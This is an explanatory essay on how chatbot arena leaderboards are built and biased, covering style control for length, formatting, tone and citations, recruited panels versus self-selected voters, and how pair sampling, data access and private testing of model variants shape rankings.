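$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here ξ is a model's score as before, each *z* is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The fit estimates the scores and weights together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

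With a length weight of 0.249, if two models have equal scores, an answer one unit longer wins 56 percent of the time. This is equivalent to a 43-point advantage on the arena's rating scale.

| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight without length | Rating points with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 3 |

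The votes reward length most. The weight for lists falls by almost three quarters when the formula includes length, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

Controlling for style rearranged the ranking. Four models that had shared sixth place ended up in fourth, sixth, eleventh and eighteenth:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling length | Controlling Markdown | Controlling both |
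|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

How far a model moves when a feature is controlled for depends on the feature's weight and on how much the model uses it compared with its opponents. Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for Markdown than for length, although length has the larger weight. In the figures, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

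### What style control may remove

Many people are wrong to read a style-controlled score as a measure of substance, because length is not pure decoration. LMSYS itself gives the example of explaining each step in a calculation, which makes an answer both longer and more useful. A refusal is short and often loses to a full answer, so it raises the weight on length even if the voter doesn't care about length.

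Suppose voters give useful content a weight δ, and an answer that is one unit longer contains λ more units of useful content on average. Voters may also like length for its own sake, with a weight γ. The formula includes length but not usefulness, so the fitted weight on length will be roughly

$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \delta\lambda$$

At one extreme, γ is 0.249 and the extra length is padding that fools voters. At the other, γ is zero and voters are rewarding extra information. Both cases could produce the same votes and the same adjusted ranking. The adjustment takes 43 points from a model that writes one unit more than its opponents, which is right in the first case but penalises the model for being informative in the second.

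A developer choosing an assistant may still care about style, even if all the extra length is padding. Headings can help a reader find the right paragraph, and a clear answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts. The adjusted ranking estimates how the models would compare if they all wrote in the same style, but users see each model's own style.

Style control can also remove too little, because the four features leave out tone. In a later post, Arena added emoji count and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. A positive tone had a strong positive weight, even when Arena left out the formatting features. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

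Very positive answers won 64 percent of battles against neutral ones and 78 percent against negative ones. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect the quality of the models that tend to be cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena thinks this comes from visitors who type requests such as "Roast me" and vote for the model that complies. A correction for tone would wrongly treat such votes as a preference for style rather than for following the instruction.

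Arena publishes its text, image-understanding ("vision"), search and document rankings both with and without style control. The text ranking uses style control by default, according to an October 2026 entry on LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. That entry lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 1,517 points from 10,083 votes. In Arena's ranking without style control, a Google model with the same number of votes, presumably Argon, has 1,526 points. Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry formula the default for search again in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

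### Citations in search answers

Voters can count the sources a web-searching chatbot cites faster than they can check them. Miroyan and colleagues added the number of cited sources to the Bradley–Terry formula for Search Arena and found a weight of 0.209. Between otherwise equal answers, the one with one unit more citations would win about 55 percent of the time. Length had a weight of 0.334, which corresponds to a 58 percent win rate.

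One study checked whether citations supported the claims attached to them. It split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, each paired with its citation, and a language model read the cited pages and judged whether they supported the claims. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 in predicting votes, and irrelevant ones 0.273. Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking them, which would take several minutes per answer. But the study is correlational. A model that searches more widely may collect both better information and more irrelevant links, and voters could be rewarding the information.

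Other results suggest that visitors did notice substance. An ordinary model without web access lost significantly more often in Search Arena. When the researchers put a search model into the general text arena, it did about as well as ordinary models overall and better on factual questions. These results are consistent with voters recognising missing or outdated facts, although answers written without a search also lack the citations that voters like. The three best search models, which won over 60 percent of their battles on average, were all reasoning models, and reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

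The kind of source cited also mattered. Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, with weights between 0.057 and 0.073, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, with a weight of −0.071. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found Wikipedia cited for questions about current events, such as sports news. In those cases, voters may have had good reason to prefer the answer with a newer source.

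Researchers who judge science answers have different tastes. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where 102 researchers compared chatbots' answers to scientific questions. Both chatbots in a pair had the same retrieved documents, and the researchers could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues then had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a trait grows by one standard deviation.

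| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The researchers had no significant preference for longer answers, but they favoured answers with more content that the other lacked. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, 31 annotators with PhD-level training showed the same pattern for citations. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

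Search Arena's visitors seem to like citations and researchers seem to dislike them, partly because the two studies count different things. Miroyan and colleagues count cited sources. Hou and colleagues separate the total number of citations from their diversity, which they measure by entropy. Eight citations to eight different sources have an entropy of 3 bits, while eight split evenly between two sources have only 1 bit. The researchers therefore dislike additional citations that add no diversity, and their liking for diverse sources is closer to what the visitors rewarded.

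The preferences for length are harder to reconcile. One unit of extra length adds about 8 points to an answer's chance of winning in Search Arena, but the estimate in SciArena is −1.2 points and could be zero. Hou and colleagues control for unique content, which would account for the useful part of a longer answer. The questions and models also differ, so the comparison can't show that research training removes the preference for longer answers.

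Replacing visitors with language models as judges would not remove bias from the votes. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained specifically as a reward model, showed almost no preference on length but penalised additional citations the most. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction meant to counter length bias, at least 97 percent of the judges' decisions stayed the same.

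### Voters, people in general, or quick comparison

Even if voters do like length or flattery for its own sake, self-selection may not be the reason. If the taste is particular to the hobbyists and enthusiasts who visit these sites, a better mix of people would reduce it, but a representative sample would still show it if most people share it. The format could also create the preference. Someone who skims two answers side by side may pick the one that looks more thorough, then find the same style tiresome in an assistant they use every day.

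To tell these apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A recruited panel judges battles that visitors have already judged | The people | Prompts, answers and format |
| Visitors choose between a long and a short version of one answer | The style | People, content and format |
| A random half of visitors must check facts before voting | The time and care taken | People, prompts and models |
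| People use either a wordy or a plain assistant for several weeks, assigned at random | The style | People and setting, with no side-by-side comparison |

The second comparison would also show how much of the weight on length is due to useful content, provided the rewriting changed nothing else. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. The first comparison has a weakness, because the panel would have to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted.

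Chiang and colleagues' student experts come close to providing the first comparison, but they were different people from the visitors and also spent several minutes checking facts. Comparing their judgments with the visitors' votes therefore can't separate the effect of who votes from the effect of haste.

Their sample was also too small to measure tastes. In a logistic regression on *n* evenly matched battles, the weight on a standardised feature has a standard error of about 2/√*n*. With 160 battles the standard error is 0.16, so even a weight of 0.249 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Detecting a weight of that size reliably takes about 500 battles, and showing that one group's taste is half as strong as another's takes about 4,000 battles from each group. Outsiders can already run the regression for visitors, using the released votes and the operators' public code, but collecting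 4,000 battles from a comparison group would be expensive.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. People who choose to visit an arena are therefore not the only ones who undervalue accuracy. But these judges were also comparing answers, so the comparison format could still explain the result.

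The researchers who voted on SciArena also compared answers side by side, but they showed no clear preference for longer answers. The format alone evidently doesn't produce that preference in everyone.

Search Arena compared prompts on the same site and in the same format. The weight on length was 0.156 for simple factual questions, less than half of the 0.334 for all prompts. Visitors' preference for length therefore seems to depend partly on the request. Votes from an arena with an unusual mix of prompts could give a wrong estimate of the average preference for length, even if its visitors had ordinary tastes.

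Votes from people who did not set out to compare models could help show whether motive affects judgment. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its single-model chats into battles. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder than those in ordinary battles, and more often about coding. According to the changelog, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Arena could also fit the style weights separately for these votes. If these voters favoured long answers less than ordinary battle voters did on matched prompts, that would suggest that people who come to compare models judge differently from people with work to do.

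The other source is SEAL Showdown, a ranking by Scale AI, another company that sells data labelling. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application that occasionally asks registered users to compare two models' answers. Users can decline only before the answers appear, so a dull or difficult pair can't affect that decision. Scale AI controls for length, Markdown and loading time. If its users gave length the same weight as Arena's visitors do, the visitors' eagerness to test models would be unlikely to explain their preference for longer answers. But both sites show two answers at once, and neither measures whether people still prefer longer answers after a month of reading them.

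## What changes when participants are recruited

An arena's votes can't show whether a different crowd would have ranked the models differently, because nobody knows who cast them. Researchers who recruit participants can record their age, country and politics, then compare the groups. Three large projects have done this:

| Collection | Participants | Where | What they judged | Models | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
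| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | 21 | £9 an hour |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | UK and US | About 24,000 pairs of conversations | 28 | £9 an hour |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 20 prompts each, with prepared answers | Not a contest | Not given |
| Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 | The same five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Not a contest | $28–90 an hour |

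Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants. They matched samples in the UK and the US to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Participants filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked to chatbots in November and December 2023. The researchers asked each of them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

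HUMAINE is closer to an arena. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) showed each participant two unnamed models side by side and let the participant choose the topic. Participants had to send at least three messages before picking a winner or a tie, both overall and on four narrower criteria. The 119,890 judgments come to about one comparison per participant, so a few heavy users can't dominate the results as they dominate the fiction in WildChat. All three authors work for Prolific, which stands to gain if developers stop trusting free votes from, in Petrova and colleagues' words, "whoever shows up to vote".

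*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Meta, produced two Community Alignment collections, a survey and a dataset, to study how people's values affect which answer they choose. The polling company YouGov recruited survey participants to match each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Separate paid annotators produced the dataset by choosing among four answers to preset prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

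### Which traits divide people

In HUMAINE, preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first overall. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5 percent compared with 9.7 percent among the youngest.

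To separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot *i* has a general score θᵢ and an adjustment *u* for each group. For a participant in age group *a*, ethnic group *e* and political group *p*, the advantage of chatbot *i* over chatbot *j* is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left[(u_{i,a} + u_{i,e} + u_{i,p}) - (u_{j,a} + u_{j,e} + u_{j,p})\right]$$

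and the chance that the participant chooses *i* is

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

where a larger ν means more ties. The final ranking weights each group's adjustment by the group's share in the census. Arena can't make this correction without knowing its voters' ages. The method has limits too, since it adds the three effects together and would miss a taste found only among, say, older Democrats.

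The rank shifts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in votes could move one several places. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, so a model's raw win rate within a group has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Some of the 1.3-place shift for ethnicity may therefore be noise. But group sizes are similar for all three traits, so noise is unlikely to explain why age stands out.

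Even a moderate age effect could change a model's place on a leaderboard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wins 58 percent of battles among people under 35, 50 percent in middle age and 44 percent among people over 55. In a population split 30:35:35 between these groups, it wins 50.3 percent overall. On a site where the split is 70:25:5, it wins 55.3 percent. The difference is equivalent to about 35 rating points, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

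Petrova and colleagues did not divide people by gender, education, income or chatbot use. Arena operators think heavy use and interest in AI set their visitors apart. In PRISM's survey, 7 percent of participants said they used language models every day, and 10 percent said they were not familiar with them at all. Researchers could therefore use PRISM's public data to test whether frequent users rank models differently from everyone else, although there may be too few daily users for a precise answer.

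Kirk and colleagues found large shifts in model rankings by region. Compared with the overall PRISM ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. But these are the biggest moves among 21 models and several regions, and some would appear by chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants from the whole group, almost any of the top ten models could come first. Topics also differed between regions. Americans asked about abortion more than people anywhere else, for example, so a model could rank lower in one country because it handles the topics common there badly.

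Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that Arena's own voters disagree across languages. They grouped the released votes by the language of the prompt, the only voter trait in the data, and calculated how often two different language groups, drawn in proportion to their size, would prefer opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the rate was 42 to 47 percent, usually because voters using English favored one model and those using Chinese, Polish or Russian favored the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking outside English, although Opus was stronger overall. These pairs are the most extreme cases, and the disagreement may not reflect different tastes. The models' answers also vary by language, so Polish speakers may have the same tastes as English speakers but be voting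 against answers in bad Polish.

### Comparing a panel's ranking with the arena's

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 14 models in both. They drew 80 battles for every pair of models from each source so that the more common pairings wouldn't dominate, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did better.

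This is the most direct comparison available, but PRISM and the arena differ in more than their participants. PRISM's instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards values and controversy, whereas the arena has many programming prompts. Topic alone changed the ranking within PRISM. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. The comparison with the arena pooled all three kinds of conversation, so Zephyr's higher ranking in PRISM may have little to do with who was judging. Repeating the comparison with only the unguided conversations would remove some of the difference in topic.

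The models also behaved differently. Kirk and colleagues told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway participants. The answers averaged 89 words, which was still too short for a model to win with a long, formatted explanation. Controversial prompts also provoke refusals, and participants rated answers containing a refusal about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale, with length and formatting held constant. This would hurt a model that refuses readily more in PRISM than on a site where people ask for code.

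The datasets also cover different periods. PRISM's conversations took place within one month, but the arena had only 9,804 battles from that month between models in both datasets, so Kirk and colleagues used battles from a longer period. Chen and colleagues found that arena voters became harsher over time, and this drift affects the arena's tie rate because Kirk and colleagues counted "both are bad" votes as ties. Ties made up 31 percent of the arena's battles and 20 percent of PRISM's, but the PRISM figure depends on the researchers' decision to count ratings within 5 points of each other as ties.

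Petrova and colleagues criticise Chatbot Arena for its self-selected users but do not compare its ranking with their own, HUMAINE. Results from Khalaf and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in Arena's pooled 2025 votes. It also won HUMAINE, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the true favourite. HUMAINE's recruited British and American participants and Arena's volunteers therefore agreed on the best model, although the two sites tested different sets of models. A clear favourite is the easiest result to reproduce, so the rest of the rankings might not match.

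### The same answers with different judges

Isolating the effect of the judges requires showing different people the same answers. In 40 cases in PRISM, at least two participants happened to type the same prompt and get an identical answer. Their ratings differed by 35 points on average, compared with 6 points when one participant rated the same answer twice because two related models had produced it. People evidently disagree about identical text, but many of these cases are greetings, and some people rate everything higher than others do. Eight participants gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores between 21 and 100, which probably reflects how they used the slider more than differences in taste.

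Zhang and colleagues' survey is a much larger test. For each prompt, participants chose from a default answer by Meta's Llama model and three prepared answers. In most sets, two of the prepared answers leaned in opposite directions, either towards religion and tradition versus secular reasoning or towards security versus self-expression, and the third fell in between. Everyone in a country chose from the same set. Most people's average choices lay near the middle, but in all five countries substantial numbers leaned in each direction. The researchers had picked answers that would reveal such differences, so the survey shows that people's values affect their choices, but not how often this happens with ordinary answers.

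Ordinary answers may differ too little in their values for anyone to express such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models, nearly all the English answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, a combination that matched only 41 percent of participants' preferences. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, four answers from one model included no traditional answer, or none that stressed security. A religious voter who sees two secular answers can only choose the better-written one. Recruiting a more varied panel would not help, because its members would face the same choice. Small differences between groups in HUMAINE may therefore partly reflect how similar the models are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same limitation with a method for finding which preferences a dataset can measure.

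For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values. They also tested this approach on PRISM's prompts, using a judge model to pick the answer closest to a given value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers expressed that value better than they had before fine-tuning only about half the time, no more than chance. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers did so 70 to 90 percent of the time.

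Comparing different judges can also show who prefers long answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 pairs of answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged every pair. They measured the preference for each trait on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait does not predict the choice. The score is the agreement beyond chance between trait and choice, multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait.

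| Judges | Taste for wordier answers | Taste for structured formatting |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref experts (two sets) | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.22 and 0.23 |
| MultiPref non-experts (two sets) | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 0.16 | 0.17 |

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same answers to the same prompts, so the difference between the two groups comes from the judges. That difference is modest, and both groups clearly favoured longer answers. The arena's lower figure comes from different prompts and models, so it doesn't show that volunteers care less about length. But it also doesn't support the idea that only arena visitors prefer long answers. PRISM's participants preferred them too, giving about 2.7 more points for every extra 100 characters. Findeis and colleagues found that participants in both PRISM and the arena favoured length, confidence and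 factual correctness, but those in PRISM preferred politer and less casual language, possibly because of its sensitive topics.

The only studies that have given answers from arena battles to other judges used experts, as Chiang and colleagues did. *VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar test in which four PhD students judged 516 battles from the arena for questions about images. Scores calculated from their choices correlated at 0.88 with those from visitors' votes. In a subset of 100 battles, visitors and students agreed on 72 percent of the choices without a tie, and students agreed with each other on 77 percent. PhD students do not represent the general public, though, and no published study seems to have given the same pairs of answers to both arena voters and a recruited panel.

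### Paid participants also choose to take part

People join Prolific by choice and decide whether to accept each task after seeing its description and pay. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants selected themselves in this way. Matching a sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity doesn't make it typical in other respects. About 59 percent of PRISM's participants had a university degree and 57 percent had no religious affiliation, which matters in a study of values. YouGov's respondents also signed up to answer surveys, even if the company balances them on more traits.

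Paid participants may also have nothing they need to ask. PRISM's messages averaged 13 words, usually a single sentence, while those in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 70 tokens. With messages that short, few people in PRISM can have pasted in a letter to improve or a program to fix. In HUMAINE, a language model classed 71.5 percent of conversations as information seeking and 10.5 percent as personal advice. Once the other named categories are counted, at most 11 percent can be writing, compared with 28 percent of ChatGPT conversations. The two classifications differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that paid participants ask questions instead of bringing their work.

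Health was HUMAINE's most common subject, at 12.9 percent, more than twice its share of ChatGPT use. The panel therefore covers a subject that gets too little coverage on free sites, but it overrepresents health and underrepresents writing. Weighting participants to match the census would not correct either error, because both are about what people typed, not who they were.

Payment gives people a reason to hurry or to let a chatbot write their messages. HUMAINE used a small language model to check for one-word messages, copied text and attempts to game the system. It warned offenders and removed them after three warnings, which affected fewer than 1.6 percent of the sample. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues checked 100 texts by hand and judged that people had written all of them, but newer chatbots' writing is harder to recognise.

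Panels cost far more per judgment than volunteers. A HUMAINE comparison took about 15 minutes, so at £9 an hour it cost £2.25 before the platform's fees. Judging ready-made answers is cheaper. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), 454 Prolific workers made 13,000 judgments of prepared pairs, and each worker received $1.15 plus 50 cents per judgment. With fees of about 43 percent, the total was roughly 77 cents per judgment. At this rate, having a panel judge 4,000 released arena battles would cost about $3,000, or several times that if the answers were long. Matching Arena's 82 million votes would cost $63 million.

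Recruited data are more useful for studying individual users and how their judgments differ. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots tailored to individual users, builds on PRISM because few other datasets connect people's backgrounds and stated wishes with their ratings. In the Community Alignment dataset, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. These shared prompts let researchers study disagreement about a single prompt, which is almost impossible on an arena where every visitor enters a new one.

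### When volunteers are the better choice

Volunteers bring their own needs and can tell whether an answer met them. Their prompts change with current events, whereas a panel's prompts reflect the weeks in which it ran. PRISM, for example, has a cluster of conversations about Christmas. People also make requests on free sites that they would be unlikely to make in a paid task. Kirk and colleagues put the toxic share of PRISM at 0.06 percent, even though they had asked participants for controversy, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6 percent of user turns in WildChat. A developer who wants to know how a model handles such requests would learn little from a panel.

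*GameArena* (2024) compares Chatbot Arena with a rival platform that tests models through games. The researchers, who built the rival platform, paid 100 people to try both. Only 45 percent enjoyed voting on Chatbot Arena, and fewer than 40 percent were satisfied with the experience. The researchers had an interest in that outcome, but the result suggests that the volunteers who vote regularly in an arena come from the minority who like comparing answers. It doesn't show that this minority prefers different answers from other people.

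Whether a small panel or a huge crowd gives the better estimate depends on how far each is from the target population. Suppose that a model would win a share *p* of battles in that population. An arena has so many votes that its random error is negligible, but self-selection shifts its result by *b*. A panel of *n* independent judgments has a smaller shift *c* as well as random error. The panel's average squared error is smaller when

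$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2 - c^2}$$

For two evenly matched models, just over 100 judgments from an unbiased paid panel give a more accurate result than any number of votes from an arena that is off by 5 percentage points. If the arena is off by only 1 point, the same panel needs more than 2,500 judgments for each pair of models. If the arena is off by 5 points and the panel by 4, the panel needs about 280. If the panel is off by at least as much as the arena, no number of paid judgments is enough.

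Nobody has measured *b* or *c*. Giving the same battles to the volunteers and the panel would reveal the difference between them, but if the panel shares the volunteers' bias, the two groups would agree and still misrepresent everyone else's preferences.

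## Which models are shown and which conversations are released

Site operators and AI companies, as well as visitors, select what ends up in these datasets. Companies decide which of their models enter an arena. Operators decide which models answer, and then publish only part of what they have collected.

### Default models and prompt limits

Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, generated about half of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M because the site offered it by default. Training on these answers therefore teaches a new model to imitate Vicuna about half of the time.

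The default model also affects what users type, because every message after the first follows an answer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared near-identical prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 groups of conversations with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again, and the effect was among the largest for Vicuna's users. The other six groups showed no clear effect. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of the prompts that a moderation tool rated as even slightly risky. If LMSYS had made that model the default, the same visitors would probably have sent fewer follow-up messages on sensitive subjects.

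Sites also limit what people can ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that Chatbot Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words. Users therefore couldn't paste in a long contract.

### How an arena draws its pairs

With 50 models, an arena has 1,225 possible pairs, and in many of them the winner is obvious. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its margin of error. In simplified form, if the first model has won a share *p* of the pair's *n* votes, the chance of drawing the pair is proportional to

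$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}}$$

Under this rule, the site would show an evenly matched pair with 100 votes 2.3 times as often as a pair with 100 votes in which one model wins 95 percent, and about eight times as often as an evenly matched pair with 400 votes. In a simulation based on past votes, choosing pairs at random took 54 percent more votes than the rule to estimate the win rates to a given precision, but only 5 percent more to estimate the scores.

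The operators correct for the uneven sampling of pairs by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. This would be unnecessary if the Bradley–Terry formula described every pair correctly, since any selection of pairs would then lead to the same scores. But *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1.8 million Arena votes, battles between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. If that factor multiplies the difference in scores, a new version predicted to beat the old one 60 percent of the time would win about 64 percent.

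The weighted scores therefore still depend on which models are on the list. A company with ten similar models on the site adds 45 pairs of similar models, and each counts as much as any other pair. Uneven draws can also affect the margins of error. In simulations in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), when the draw was uneven, some of the 90 percent intervals contained the true difference between two scores less than 90 percent of the time.

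Because model pairs are drawn at random, each pair gets the same mix of visitors on average at any given time, even if some pairs are weighted more heavily than others.

### Unequal sampling and access to data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. They began the study after noticing that the arena showed one of Cohere's open models less often than proprietary models.

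OpenAI and Google each had a single model appear in up to 34 percent of a day's battles. The maximum was 22 percent for xAI, 17.9 percent for Meta and 3.3 percent for Reka, a small start-up. These figures are rough because they rely on about 5,800 battles that Singh and colleagues collected over three months, or some 65 a day, and because a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high day. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the tenfold gap between Reka and the two leading companies.

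Arena did not deny the gap, but replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It added that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This aim differs from reducing uncertainty, and Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was using the rule its founders had proposed.

More battles also bring a company more data. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share from the number of battles its models played:

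| Type of model | Share of arena data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% (OpenAI 20.4%, Google 19.2%) |
| Open-weight: the developer publishes the trained model (83 models) | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source (41 models) | 8.9% |

Arena's dispute with the study is over whether "open" includes models such as Meta's Llama, since their numbers nearly agree. Arena objected that the study put open models at 8.8 percent when the official figure was 40.9 percent, but the two open groups in the table add up to 38.6 percent.

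Shares of battles understate the inequality. A company that runs its own model for the arena receives every prompt the model answers, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20 percent of the data. If that limit applied to all developers of open models, their share of the prompts that companies receive would fall from 38.6 to about 11 percent. The true figure is higher because some of these developers run their own models.

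Recent prompts are valuable because visitors submit some of them again. In Cohere's records, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Companies with more of this data can fit their models more closely to what the arena's visitors ask, and a fine-tuning experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that this raises scores on arena-style questions.

### Retired models and changing visitors

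Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. The share of models affected was modestly higher for open models (88 to 89 percent) than for proprietary ones (80 percent).

A retired model receives no new votes, but the arena's visitors keep changing. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent of the arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Search Arena's 41.7 percent that spring therefore seems to reflect a change across the whole site. A model that was good at Russian but left the arena in 2023 missed most of the Russian votes. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. Weighting by pair can't correct this, because the retired model has no votes from the later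 period.

### Testing many versions in private

A company can enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see their scores and publish only the version it prefers. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main arena between January and March 2025, plus another 16 from Meta in the arena for images. They identified the variants by asking each one who had made it, so some attributions may be wrong.

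Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If the scores of *N* variants scatter around their average with standard deviation *s*, the best one will exceed the average by about

$$c_N \, s$$

where *c* is 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.87 for 20, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, assuming a normal distribution. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average, which implies a spread of about 27 points. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a spread of only 5 points.

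If three in ten battles are ties, a score from 3,000 votes has a random error of roughly five points. Arena's estimate therefore matches what would happen if all 50 variants were equally good and the winner were just lucky. With 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the same luck would add about 19 points to the winner's score.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly noted that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can pick the higher score gains from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

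When the variants really differ, most of the gain isn't luck. Let their true arena scores have standard deviation τ, and let *s* now stand for the random error alone. The expected gain from picking the top scorer then splits into two parts:

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{c_N\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} \qquad \text{luck} = \frac{c_N\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

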